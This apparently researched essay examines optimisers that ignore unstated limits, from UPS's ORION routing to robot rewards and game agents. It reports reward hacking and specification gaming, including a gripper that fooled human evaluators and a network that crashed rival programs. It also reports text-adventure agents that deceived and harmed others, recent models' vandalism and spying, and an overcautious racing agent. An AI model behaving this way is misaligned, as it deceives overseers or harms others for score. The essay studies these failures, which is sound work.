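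An antenna design shows how a plan becomes so fragile. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's survey describes an antenna made of 40 rings, whose designer chooses how strongly to weight each ring's signal. The combined signal should be close to 1 in the wanted directions and as weak as possible elsewhere. On paper, the optimal design limits the unwanted signal to 0.018. In simulations with manufacturing errors of up to 0.1% in each weight, the unwanted signal was between 97 and 536. Errors that small can add up to 97 only if the individual signals total at least 97,000. The optimal design must therefore consist of enormous signals that cancel almost perfectly, which makes it useless in a real antenna. A robust design kept the unwanted signal at about 0.065 despite the errors.

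The survey's example of a truss, a frame of connected bars, is closer to a case of an unstated limit. The designers wanted the stiffest frame of a given weight under one load, so the optimiser put material only where it resisted that load. A load 1% as large, applied in another direction, deformed the frame 17 times as much as the main load did. Any engineer would expect a frame to withstand a small sideways push, but the objective did not include one. When Ben-Tal and Nemirovski required the frame to withstand a set of small extra loads as well, the new design was only 0.24% less stiff under the main load.

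### The price of a safety margin

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski also found that guarding against errors of 0.1% never worsened the objective by more than 1% in the NETLIB problems. Many plans that are almost as good as the optimum are much less fragile, but an ordinary linear program does not favour them.

Larger margins can be expensive. Roos and den Hertog report that guarding against errors of 1% raised the cost of some solutions by up to 10%. In extreme cases no plan satisfies every constraint for every possible error, so the method returns nothing. They warn that planners may then go back to the fragile solution. They propose limiting the total expected violation across all the constraints instead of forbidding any violation. For some problems where full protection raises the cost by more than 4%, they found plans that removed over half of the expected violation while raising the cost by 0.1%.

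Robust optimisation works because the planner can say which numbers might be wrong and by how much. It would have protected Dantzig from a small error in the figure for vinegar, but not from the bouillon, because his model had no salt limit to add a margin to.

### Routes that drivers could not use

The delivery company UPS ran into missing limits on a much larger scale. Holland, Levis and colleagues (2017), in *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes*, describe how the company built ORION, which tells its 55,000 US drivers what order to make their deliveries in. A typical driver has 140 to 160 stops a day. Before ORION, UPS engineers drew a "base route" by hand through every street in an area and kept it for two years or more. Drivers followed it loosely, adjusting it each day because some streets had no deliveries and some packages had deadlines.

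The first version of ORION treated the job as a travelling salesman problem with time windows. It looked for the cheapest order of the day's stops that met every promised delivery time. Laboratory tests suggested that it would save money. The team then spent several months following its routes in a car and improving it, and concluded that drivers would not be able to use the routes. UPS stopped the tests and gave the team twelve months to prove the idea or close the project.

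Holland and colleagues list what had gone wrong. The routes changed from day to day, while UPS had trained its drivers to follow regular patterns that, for example, avoided a school when children were leaving. The algorithm ignored how workers had loaded the van, so drivers took longer to find each package. It sometimes scheduled deliveries to businesses near the end of the day, when those customers expected the driver to collect their outgoing packages. The maps also put some customers in the wrong place and gave wrong travel times.

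These are different kinds of failure. The bad maps were errors in the model, like Dantzig's vinegar. The time spent looking for packages should have been in the objective, because UPS pays its drivers for it. Regular routes and sensible hours for business customers were limits that everyone at UPS respected but few people had written down. Jack Levis, who led the project, told Zicari (2017), in *Big Data at UPS. Interview with Jack Levis*, that the company had "many guidelines but few rules". He also recalled that when the system gave bad answers, the team at first blamed the algorithm, although the maps were at fault.

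For the second version, the team chose one route in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, corrected its map and spent months building routes for it by hand. The operations researchers treated the task as a mathematical problem, while the industrial engineers judged the results by UPS's existing methods. Everyone agreed that routes should be consistent, but nobody could define consistency precisely, and progress stopped for a while.

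They got round this by using the base route. From past deliveries, they worked out the range of positions that each customer would have had if drivers had followed the base route exactly. One customer might have been third on some days and tenth on others. ORION then minimised a total made up of

- the cost of driving and serving customers
- the cost of waiting
- a penalty for each late delivery, which grew with the delay
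- a penalty for each customer placed outside their usual range, which grew with the distance from it.

The range is a soft bound, so the system can go outside it if the saving is greater than the penalty. A local planner can adjust the bounds, for example to keep drivers closer to the base route before Christmas, when their vans are full.

The team also wanted fewer left turns and less zigzagging across busy streets, both of which are likely to cause accidents. They added a penalty to any trip between two stops that would involve either manoeuvre. Like the coffee robot with its penalty for spills, ORION can still include a left turn if it saves enough to outweigh the penalty.

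Engineers had drawn the base route to serve businesses early, avoid congestion and keep travel times short, and drivers had used it for years. Staying near it kept ORION within many limits that nobody had to name and that would have been hard to capture in a list of rules. It also preserved some of the old inefficiency, which local planners later reduced by studying ORION's routes and improving the base routes.

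In October 2007, after about ten months of testing and refinement, the team took UPS's vice president of industrial engineering on a demonstration ride. Halfway through, he stopped it and asked whether UPS had spent years telling its drivers to do the wrong thing and rewarding them for it. But when the team tried the system in 2008 on every route at a centre with about 20 drivers, they at first found no overall improvement. The benefits appeared after the team added staff, corrected the data and trained the drivers. They repeated the test at two more centres in 2009 and then at another eight.

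UPS extended ORION to all its US drivers between 2012 and 2016. The work needed 700 full-time staff, who spent an average of six days preparing each route. UPS put the total cost at $295 million. By December 2015 the system had saved $320 million, and the company expected it to save $300 million to $400 million and 100 million miles of driving a year once every driver used it. These figures come from UPS, though from a finance unit with no stake in the project. Part of the saving came from visiting the same neighbourhood less often. On one route, this and other changes cut 30 miles from the driver's day.

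ORION is good evidence that engineers can repair an optimiser that ignores unstated limits, and that the repaired system can still beat the old human plans. It is weaker evidence about which repair mattered most, because UPS changed the algorithm, the maps and the training together. The repairs also depended on the fact that people could drive the routes and reject them before any customer relied on the system.

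### When someone else has to follow the plan

Dantzig could refuse to drink the vinegar. His colleague Ray Fulkerson had teased him about the experiment, saying that they solved models to produce schedules "for others to follow, not for ourselves". People often follow plans whose objectives someone else wrote, and in those cases a missing limit may not harm the planner.

Staff scheduling is a simple case. Suppose a shop opens from nine to five and needs one assistant all day and a second from twelve to two, and the manager asks a program to minimise paid hours. The program could give one person the whole day and another a two-hour shift at lunchtime, or it could have one work from nine to two and the other from twelve to five. Both plans take ten paid hours, so the program may choose either, even though a two-hour shift may hardly be worth the trip to work. A minimum shift of four hours would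 rule out the first plan without adding paid hours.

Late changes are harder to prevent, because the shop gains from them. If rain is forecast and the shop can manage with one assistant, cancelling the lunchtime shift the night before saves two hours' wages. The assistant loses that pay and may already have paid for childcare. If the shop had to pay half the wages for any shift it cancelled late, the program would still cancel, because the shop would save one hour's wages. A rule requiring two weeks' notice would protect the assistant, but the shop would pay for two unneeded hours on every quiet day.

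Much of the trouble that the first version of ORION caused drivers also cost UPS money. Holland and colleagues estimate that one wasted minute per driver per day costs the company $15 million a year, so it had good reason to care how long drivers spent searching for packages. The evidence that ORION made drivers safer is weaker. Some drivers felt that it had, because they no longer had to plan a route and could concentrate on the road, but Holland and colleagues give no accident rates from before and after. Every driver took two simulated rides in their own van before having to follow the new routes. Some could still plan better routes than ORION did, and a small percentage of drivers and managers continued to dislike it.

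## What did robot builders find?

The ORION team found many of its missing limits by driving the routes. Robot builders, by contrast, usually start in a simulator, a program that calculates how a robot's body would move, because a robot learning by trial and error falls a lot and a real one would break. They write a reward, train a policy in the simulator until it scores well, and copy it onto the real robot, a step called sim-to-real transfer.

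The reward is usually a weighted sum. For a walking robot it might be

reward = w₁ × (match to the commanded speed) − w₂ × (motor effort) − w₃ × (foot slip) + …

The designers choose the weights, train the robot, see how it moves, and adjust the weights. Several of the best-known stories about badly behaved optimisers come from this stage.

### Rewards for getting closer

In the late 1990s, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm of the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"; Randløv, 1998) describes the first stage, in which the agent only had to stay upright. It controlled the handlebars and could lean, and its only reward signal was a penalty for falling. It took about 500 falls on average to learn. The reward did not depend on direction, and one agent's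 rides wandered across a map that covered three-quarters of a kilometre from top to bottom.

Randløv also described, in much milder terms, what Byrnes would later call ruthlessness. Her example was an agent that runs a factory machine and lowers the temperature when it gets too high. She explained that temperature matters to the agent only because very high temperatures have led to punishment.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) gave an agent a goal to ride to. At first they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

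Suppose the agent earned one point for each metre it moved towards the goal and lost nothing for moving away. If the goal is far away, riding in a circle with a radius of 30 metres takes the bicycle about 60 metres closer and then 60 metres back, so each lap earns about 60 points for no progress. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides that quotes the two researchers, gives a simpler example. Each step loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and the designer adds 3 points for each step in the right direction. A step forward then earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so an agent that goes back and forth for long enough will outscore one that finishes. If the designer also subtracts 3 points for each step back, going back and forth no longer gains points. This is a simple case of potential-based shaping, which adds guidance without changing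 which policy is best.

The bicycle story has changed in the retelling. In *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) the circles are small, and in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) the bicycle circles the goal. The 2024 paper also describes a soccer robot from the 1990s that was rewarded for touching the ball and learned to stand next to it and vibrate. In each case, the designers rewarded a sign of progress and the agent earned the reward without doing the task. Nothing outside the task was harmed, so the bicycle is an example of specification gaming and provides little evidence about unstated limits.

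### The brick that the arm turned over

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, wanted a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. When they rewarded only a finished stack, the arm learned nothing, because random movements almost never produce one. They therefore rewarded each stage, at every one of the attempt's 150 time steps:

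| Stage | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Fingers close to the first brick | 0.125 |
| First brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Bricks stacked | 1.00 |

Smaller rewards in between rose as the arm approached the first brick, and then as it carried that brick towards the second.

Popov and colleagues reasoned that the brick could be 3 cm up only if the arm was holding it. But while designing the reward, they calculated the brick's height from the wrong point on the brick. This is why the arm flipped it over in the case that Krakovna and colleagues describe. Popov and colleagues mention the error in part of one sentence, along with two other surprises. In one, the arm gripped the brick in a way that made stacking impractical. In the other, the arm kept holding the brick because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began.

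The arm that wouldn't let go of the brick may have been failing to maximise its reward rather than exploiting it. Under the published rewards, holding the brick for the whole attempt would earn at most 75 points, while arms that reliably stacked the bricks averaged over 100. If the earlier rewards were similar, this arm resembles Shah and colleagues' agent that cut down all its trees.

The trained arm stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials. Popov and colleagues also found a way to avoid rewarding the intermediate stages, which removed the measurement that the arm had exploited. They started the arm at random points along a successful attempt, sometimes with the brick already in its grip. From there it often came close enough to a finished stack to learn from the final reward alone.

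### The gripper that seemed to hold the object

Designers can also let people judge the robot's behaviour. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of short clips and asked which was better. They used the answers to train a reward model, then trained the robot to score well on it. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such judgements, which took a person less than an hour. Writing a reward for the same trick by hand took the researchers two hours, and the resulting flip was less elegant.

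The method failed on a grasping task, where a simulated robot moved its gripper between the camera and the object and only appeared to be holding it. The researchers added thick white lines to help the evaluators judge depth, which solved this particular problem.

OpenAI describes the robot as tricking the evaluators, but it didn't need a concept of an evaluator to do so. If evaluators preferred clips in which the gripper covered the object, training would have made that position more common. Of the three cases, this is still the closest to Byrnes's example of a system that learns to avoid getting caught lying. Better depth cues removed one of the evaluators' blind spots, but the reward still depended on what they could see.

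### Creatures that evolved in faulty simulators

Evolutionary algorithms also search for high scores. They copy the best designs with random changes, score the copies and repeat. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories about such algorithms from the work of more than 50 researchers. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on mailing lists and chose the "greatest hits" from 90 submissions, so the number of stories can't be used to estimate how common the behaviour is.

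Some of the stories involve a flawed measure, and others a flawed simulation:

| What the researchers measured | What evolved | Where the high score came from |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed over ten seconds | Tall, rigid creatures that fell over | The measure |
| Height of the centre of gravity, as a test of jumping | Tall towers that stood still | The measure |
| Height reached by the block that started lowest | Creatures like long poles, which somersaulted without jumping | The measure |
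| Swimming speed | Creatures that twitched small body parts | Errors in calculating fast motion |
| Speed of a soft robot | Tiny bodies that vibrated across the floor | Errors in detecting contact with the ground |
| Low stress on a landing aircraft | Enormous braking forces | Numbers too large for the computer to store |

In the jumping experiments, fixing one exploit led to another. When Peter Krcah found that some creatures scored well just by being tall, he began measuring the block that had started closest to the ground. Some creatures then scored nearly ten times as high. They had a heavy head on a thin pole, and as the head fell, the foot of the pole swung up into the air. Similarly, when Dantzig capped the bran in his computed diet, the program replaced it with molasses.

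In the soft-robot experiments, the simulator saved computing time by using longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells, so very small creatures could sink into the ground between steps. The simulator corrected this by pushing them upwards, and they used the push to move. The researchers added damping, set a minimum size and changed how the simulator chose its time steps.

In 1997, Robert Feldt experimented with software that controlled the brakes on an aircraft carrier's landing cable. The score rewarded low stress on the aircraft and the pilot. Some solutions used a force so large that its value rolled over to zero, and the simulator recorded a perfectly gentle landing.

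Some surprising solutions were valid. In another project, researchers asked for the fastest way a simulated six-legged robot could walk for each possible amount of foot contact with the ground. They thought it could not walk with zero contact, but it turned over and walked on its elbows, which met the request exactly.

### Why exploiting false physics is weaker evidence

The vibrating robots gained speed from energy that the simulator had created by mistake. Nobody lost anything as a result, and a real robot could not have used the same trick. The aircraft software's score included the pilot's safety, but the simulator had calculated that safety wrongly. The software was therefore not sacrificing the pilot for a better score, and a designer who cared only about the pilot could have ended up with the same software.

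When an optimiser exploits a real trade-off, the gain is genuine and someone else bears the loss. Lehman and colleagues describe a case closer to this, from experiments with small wheeled robots, some real and some simulated. The robots scored points for finding food and avoiding poison, and could signal with a blue light. In some cases, once robots had come to treat blue as a sign of food, competing robots evolved to show blue near the poison. This didn't require a simulator bug, but the experiments had made the robots rivals, so a robot could gain by misleading the others.

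False-physics exploits do support a narrower part of Byrnes's claim. They show that a search for high scores doesn't distinguish a solution its designers would accept from one they would call cheating. Krakovna and colleagues argue that the underlying problem is a designer's mistaken assumption, which is just as possible outside a simulator. For instance, someone building a traffic-control system might wrongly assume the routing software has no security holes.

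A trick that depends on a simulator bug usually fails on a real robot, which gives robot builders some protection. *Setting ourselves up for exploitation*, an Interconnects essay by a researcher who has trained simulated robots, points out that agents that work entirely in software lack this protection. Their training environment can be the same as the one they are later used in, so an exploit that works in training can keep working afterwards.

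### What goes into a walking robot's reward

Walking gives a better test of disregard for unscored things, because a robot can reach the right speed while straining its motors or stamping on the floor. In *Mechanical Intelligence-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Humanoids with Parallel Actuation* (2025), the researchers trained a humanoid robot called BRUCE with a reward that covers the following:

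| What the reward covers | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Matching the commanded speed and turning rate | The task |
| Little vertical motion, an upright and steady torso | Balance |
| Low joint torque and small actions | Saving energy, smooth motion |
| No abrupt changes of action | Smooth motion |
| Time each foot spends in the air, and its timing | A natural step |
| Little foot slip | Reliable contact with the ground |
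| A normal pose when idle | Standing properly |
| A penalty when an attempt ends early | Avoiding failures such as falls |

Only the first row describes what the robot is for. The terms for posture, slip and early endings mainly help it do that, since a robot that topples cannot follow commands. The terms for torque, abrupt actions, step timing and idle pose are mostly there to prevent damage, waste and ugly motion. Without them, a policy could follow every command and still overwork the motors, shake or shuffle.

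*Architecture Is All You Need*, another humanoid project, shows how such terms combine. The total reward in *Architecture Is All You Need* (2025) is

r = r_locomotion + 0.5 r_phase − r_strike − 0.2 r_slide − r_orient + r_clear.

The first term is a standard walking reward. The phase term gives one point for each foot that matches a planned rhythm, in which the foot should be on the ground for 55% of its cycle. If the commanded speed is close to zero, both feet should stay down. The other terms penalise foot strike, sliding and poor orientation, and reward lifting the feet clear of the ground.

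The robot may still slide a little if sliding gains enough reward elsewhere to outweigh the penalty, as with ORION's penalty for left turns. Some teams instead train walking robots under explicit limits on quantities such as torque.

### What happens without the extra terms?

In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025), researchers training robots to walk started with a short list of reward terms and added one only when they found it necessary. The main term rewarded matching the commanded speed and turning rate, and the robot also earned points for every step in which it had not fallen. According to the paper, walking rewards have often had more than 20 terms. Those longer lists are weaker evidence for default ruthlessness than they appear, because engineers may not have needed a separate rule for every part of the body.

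The short list of reward terms was enough for two humanoid robots, the G1 and the T1, and worked with three learning algorithms. The robots walked on rough ground and coped with pushes and random changes to their simulated physics. Many of the terms in longer rewards were therefore not needed for a robust walk.

One likely reason is that walking well already requires much of what the extra terms are meant to encourage. A robot that flails its arms or skids is more likely to fall, which lowers its reward, much as the coffee robot avoids a cat that would jam its wheel. The short reward is less likely to protect the motors, because a worn gearbox may fail long after training ends and the simulator may not model wear. A robust walk therefore doesn't show that the robot avoids damaging its own parts or the floor.

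Popov and colleagues tested rewards with fewer terms more directly, though their terms guided the arm rather than restrained it. With only the rewards for grasping and stacking, the arm learned to grasp, but slowly. Adding a reward for reaching the brick made it learn faster, but it learned to stack only when it also had smoothly increasing rewards. Removing guidance therefore made the arm less capable rather than more likely to break limits. A reward may have many terms only because the task was hard to learn, so the number of terms is a poor measure of how many limits the optimiser would have broken without them.

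### How designers write rewards now

Most designers still use weighted sums. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) returned to the bicycle with a modern simulator and a reward that combines balance, steering and matching a commanded speed. Unlike the reward in Randløv and Alstrøm's first attempt, it does not depend on progress towards a distant goal.

Language models now write some rewards. Text2Reward (2024), a method cited in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), uses one to generate reward code from a description of the task. Because the model was trained on a great deal of text about robots, it may add a penalty for jerky motion that the description didn't mention. But the reward is still a proxy, so someone has to check the trained robot for anything the code left out.

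Recordings of human movement can replace some of the rules about style. In the simplest version, the robot earns reward for staying close to a recorded motion. In another, called an adversarial motion prior, a second network learns to distinguish the robot's movements from recorded ones, and the robot earns reward when the network cannot tell them apart. According to *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026), researchers have used these priors in place of hand-written terms, and the resulting gaits can be energy-efficient. The designers don't have to define a natural step, much as the ORION team didn't have to define a consistent route once it had the base routes.

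*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2026) warns that this kind of training relies on other proxies besides the reward. Designers often move a robot to harder ground once it scores well on easier ground, and they judge the finished policy by summary statistics. The score or the statistics can improve without the robot getting better at what the designers want. A recorded human motion is also a proxy, since a movement that suits a human body may not suit a robot's.

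It is hard to tell whether unwanted behaviour has become rarer. Reinforcement learning now controls real walking robots, and the short humanoid reward suggests that designers need fewer corrections than they once thought. But Dharna and colleagues gathered 16 previously undocumented accounts from several areas of machine learning for their 2026 collection, and concluded that large pretrained models can make the old failures worse. Neither kind of evidence shows how often unwanted behaviour occurs. Lehman and colleagues observed that researchers tend to treat such surprises as obstacles, fix the bug and move on, so most failed drafts of a reward never appear in a paper.

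## What did builders of game-playing agents find?

Researchers who train agents to play games often don't have to write a reward, because the game already has a score. A computer calculates it exactly, and an agent can play as many rounds as the researchers can pay for. In one project, agents played 132 million rounds of hide-and-seek in 34 hours. Agents can also do little harm in a game. A chess program that sacrifices its queen hurts nobody, so its builders can let it search as hard as it can. Researchers then tend to find out quickly what they forgot to rule out.

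### Winning in ways nobody planned

CoastRunners is a video game about a boat race. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the company used the game in a benchmark for learning algorithms because it assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race quickly. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress. The trained agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it turned in a large circle to knock them over each time they came back. It repeatedly caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track. It still scored 20% higher on average than human players, and higher than an agent could by completing the course normally.

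This is much the same failure as Randløv and Alstrøm's circling bicycle, except that OpenAI took its score from the designers of CoastRunners. They wrote it for people, who already want to win the race. The fires and collisions look more like disregard for an unstated limit, since the agent accepted damage that did not lower its score. But nobody had a reason to mind damage to a simulated boat, and OpenAI called the behaviour harmless and amusing.

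OpenAI suggested several remedies, such as having the agent copy human players, most of whom would try to finish the race, or asking people to rate its attempts. It also suggested inferring a common-sense reward from many similar games, but pointed out that this could go wrong. If driving off the road carries only a small penalty in most racing games, the agent might learn to treat it as equally minor where the stakes are higher.

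An older case comes from a 1997 tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinitely large board, held by Risto Miikkulainen's graduate class at the University of Texas at Austin. According to Lehman and colleagues, most students submitted ordinary search programs, but one entry was a neural network produced by an evolutionary algorithm. Its move encoding let it choose squares extremely far away, and it evolved to play such a move straight away, which won many games. The other programs expanded their representation of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match.

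The network had no concept of computer memory. But unlike the robots that vibrated across a badly simulated floor, it gained a real advantage by harming other players, and the tournament counted its wins. The students would probably have agreed, if asked, that a player should beat the other programs at the game and leave their computers alone. The network broke that unstated limit. Although the case is small and the network was evolved, it fits Byrnes's description better than the boat does.

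### Forts, ramps and surfing

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among walls, ramps and movable boxes. At each step, every hider earned 1 point if the whole team was out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers' reward was the reverse. The agents earned nothing for touching the boxes or ramps, which they could push around and lock in place. They learned to use them anyway, because each team kept having to answer the other's latest strategy:

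| Rounds played | Team | New strategy |
|---|---|---|
| About 25 million | Hiders | Build a fort from boxes and lock it |
| About 100 million | Seekers | Climb into the fort with a ramp |
| About 110 million | Hiders | Move the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them |
| About 380 million | Seekers | Climb onto a box from a locked ramp and ride it to the fort |
| Later | Hiders | Lock every box before building |

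Baker and colleagues had expected the third strategy to be the last and were surprised by "box surfing". An agent can push itself along whether or not it is standing on the ground, so an agent on top of a box can grip the box and carry it along.

The same reward and algorithm produced both the forts and the surfing. The researchers were pleased with the forts but listed the surfing among unwanted exploits of small inaccuracies in the environment.

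OpenAI fixed other exploits. Packt Hub, summarising OpenAI's findings, lists hiders that exploited the contact physics to push ramps out of the play area, and seekers that ran a ramp into a wall at an angle that launched them into the air. When there was no penalty for leaving the area, hiders in rare cases took a box and ran away with it endlessly. The published version of the game subtracts 10 points from an agent that goes too far outside, ten times the reward for one step of successful hiding.

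"Rare" describes one exploit in one game. More generally, OpenAI's *Emergent tool use* says agents "quite often" find an unintended way to exploit an environment or its physics engine. This comes from people who built such environments, so it supports the claim that builders see this behaviour regularly. But it is evidence about loopholes rather than harm to bystanders, because the only people to hurt in hide-and-seek are the other team, and making them lose is the objective.

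### AlphaGo and the half-point win

Ignoring what the reward leaves out can be harmless. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, was trained only on whether it won or lost, not on the margin. It would therefore choose a move with a 95% chance of winning by half a point over one with a 90% chance of winning by 20 points. When AlphaGo was ahead, it often played moves that gave away points but made the win safer, and in 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, by half a point.

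AlphaGo's objective gave no weight to the margin of victory, though a human player might prefer a big win to a narrow one. The program therefore gave up points for safety whenever it could, just as the coffee robot gives up watering time for deliveries. Nobody needed to correct this, because a half-point win is a complete victory under the rules of Go. If DeepMind had scored the margin instead, the program would have taken more risks and lost more games.

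### Measuring harm in adventure stories

In 2023, Alexander Pan, who had also run the experiments with faulty rewards for traffic and COVID policy, and a larger team released MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark for studying how reward-trained agents treat others. It consists of 134 text adventures with more than 572,000 scenes. The agent reads a scene, picks an action from a list and earns points for reaching the story's goals. Separate labels, which don't affect the points, record whether each action involves, for example, killing, stealing or deception, how much power it brings the agent, and whether it makes other characters worse off.

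The survey *AI Deception* (2023) summarises the original results as showing that agents trained by reinforcement learning without ethical safeguards achieved the most and behaved the worst. GPT-4, which was not trained on the games, also showed a sharp trade-off between success and good behaviour.

In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on ten of the games and added newer methods. They report points as a percentage of those available, and harm on a scale where an agent that picks actions at random scores 100.

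| Agent | Points | Ethical violations | Power gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained on points only | 29.7 | 162 | 164 |
| Trained with an "artificial conscience" | 27.7 | 106 | 106 |
| Trained on points, then steered | 15.6 | 100 | 96 |
| Language model (Llama 2) | 12.8 | 104 | 101 |
| The same model, asked to be ethical | 12.4 | 97 | 99 |

The agent trained on points committed 62% more violations than the random one. Neither agent gives any weight to harm, so they should have committed about the same number if harm brought no advantage in these stories. The increase therefore reflects how often harm helped the trained agent score points. Some of it may also come from agents that got further into a story and so had more chances to do wrong, because the benchmark adds up violations over the whole playthrough.

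The choice of games also means that the 62% can't be used as an estimate for games in general. Pan's team picked the benchmark's 30 test games because reward-trained agents behaved badly in them, and Mujtaba and colleagues then took the ten that covered the most kinds of harm. The figure does show that ordinary training produces cruel behaviour in adventure games that reward it.

The artificial conscience came from Pan's team. While the agent is learning, a separate language model rates how harmful each action is. Let Q(s, a) be the agent's estimate of the future points from taking action a in situation s. If the harm rating passes a threshold, the agent uses

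Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − λ

where λ sets how much a harmful action costs. In the 2025 experiment this removed about nine-tenths of the violations in excess of the random agent's, and the agent lost only 7% of its points. Most of the harm had evidently been worth very little to the agent. It had chosen a harmful action for a small gain, or for none, when a cleaner one would have done nearly as well.

Mujtaba and colleagues' own method changes a trained agent's choices as it plays, by combining the agent's preferences with the output of a classifier that recognises a particular kind of harm. Weighting the two equally brought violations down to the random level, but the agent lost almost half its points. The comparison is a little unfair to this method, because each version steered away from only one kind of harm, and the method has the advantage of not requiring retraining. Still, an agent that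 learns with the penalty in place can look for other routes to the same goal, which an agent that meets the penalty only after training has never practised.

Suppressing one harm sometimes increased another, though usually a milder one. Agents that killed and injured less tended to deceive and spy more, probably because lying was often the alternative to violence in the stories.

These agents are now mostly of historical interest, and the benchmark itself is more dated than the idea behind it. *Porting MACHIAVELLI to Inspect*, a 2026 forum post, describes a re-run with recent Claude models from Anthropic. The models were surprisingly often no better than random, and in a couple of cases clearly worse, with Opus inclined to vandalism and Sonnet to spying. The post's author ran each game only once per model, and ran out of credit after 24 games with Opus. The benchmark also shows a language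 model only the current scene, with no record of earlier ones, so the model can't plan a betrayal or remember a promise. Results close to random under those conditions are weak evidence of how such a model would behave with a goal and a memory.

### The car that had to learn manners

In 2020, Sony AI set out to build an agent, Gran Turismo Sophy, that could beat the best human players of Gran Turismo Sport, a PlayStation racing simulator. In official races, human judges called stewards penalise drivers who are at fault in collisions, but a little accidental contact is acceptable. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes the rules as ambiguous and the stewards' decisions as dependent on context, such as how the contact affects the other car a moment later. The game could report to the agent that two cars had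 touched, but not which driver was at fault.

Sony AI's *Training the World’s Fastest Gran Turismo Racer* (2022) describes an agent that needed only a few rewards and penalties for simple driving. It earned points for progress along the track and lost them for leaving it, hitting walls or letting its tyres slip. Without the penalty for leaving the track, the agent cut corners so much on the Circuit de la Sarthe that the game would have added 28 seconds to its time.

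When the team rewarded only progress, the agent learned to follow a fast opponent and collect its points without risking a crash, instead of racing. The team therefore also rewarded it for gaining ground on nearby cars. They deducted the same amount when it lost ground, so that it could not earn points by repeatedly falling back and catching up, a loophole like the one the circling bicycle had exploited.

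Other drivers' safety was harder to put into the reward. Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes several attempts. The team first penalised the agent for any collision, whoever caused it, and the agent became too cautious, braking near other cars and giving way when they approached. To show the effect clearly, the team trained one version with very large penalties. That version pulled over, waited for everyone to pass and then drove round the track alone.

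To see why, suppose passing a car earns 10 points and carries a 2% risk of contact. If the penalty for contact is 100 points, the expected loss is 2 points and the agent should try to pass. If the penalty is 5,000 points, the expected loss is 100 points and the agent should stay well away from other cars. The parked car was useless as a racing driver, even though it always stayed within the limit.

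Next, the team tried to penalise only the collisions that the agent had caused. They considered training a classifier to assign blame, but had too few labelled collisions, so they wrote rules by hand after talking to stewards. Every version had loopholes, and the agent found ways to hit opponents without being penalised. For instance, a rule that always blamed the car behind would not penalise the agent for cutting in front of another car and braking. Wurman and colleagues report that drivers and stewards found the agent more aggressive as the team tried to model blame more accurately.

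Some of the best drivers at Polyphony Digital, the developer of Gran Turismo, raced the latest agents shortly before the first public event in July 2021. The agents shoved opponents out of the way and blocked them when they tried to pass. The verdict was that stewards would throw the agents out of a real event. Sony AI says the test took place just over a week before the event, but in Digital Trends' *Gran Turismo Sophy devs explain how it taught an AI racer sportsmanlike conduct*, project leader Peter Wurman remembered it as two weeks before.

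In the time left, the team settled on a combination. Whenever the agent touched another car, it lost

- a small fixed amount, whoever was to blame
- an amount proportional to the square of the difference in speed, if it had run into the car in front
- on the Sarthe track, a further amount if the collision was probably its own doing, such as a sideswipe on a straight.

The fixed penalty closed the loopholes because it applied to every contact. The other two penalties dealt with the worst behaviour, so the fixed one could stay small enough not to make the agent overly cautious.

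The penalty for any contact had made earlier agents timid, but it no longer did, partly because the agent had become a better driver. In the made-up example, a driver who can pass with a 0.02% risk of contact has an expected penalty of 1 point even when the penalty for contact is 5,000. The team had enlarged the neural network, improved the learning algorithm and changed how the agent perceived other cars. An early version sensed them through virtual rays that had blind spots and didn't directly show a car's speed, so some of the early collisions may have been misjudgements that no penalty could have prevented.

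The choice of training opponents mattered just as much. Copies of the agent made poor opponents because a person may brake a fraction of a second earlier than the agent would, and a car following closely then hits the person's car. In a later experiment, the team trained five agents against each of three groups of opponents. Agents trained only against the game's built-in drivers caused many collisions. Those trained against aggressive opponents learned that being near another car usually ended in a crash, so they kept their distance and raced badly. Agents trained against a hand-picked mixture of built-in drivers and well-behaved earlier agents had the best results for both collisions and racing.

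### How well did it behave?

Four copies of Sophy raced four of Japan's best players on 2 July 2021. The humans won by 86 points to 70. The agents received two collision infractions and one warning, and the humans received one infraction. Michael Spranger, Sony AI's chief operating officer, told Digital Trends that the agents had lost because they were now too timid.

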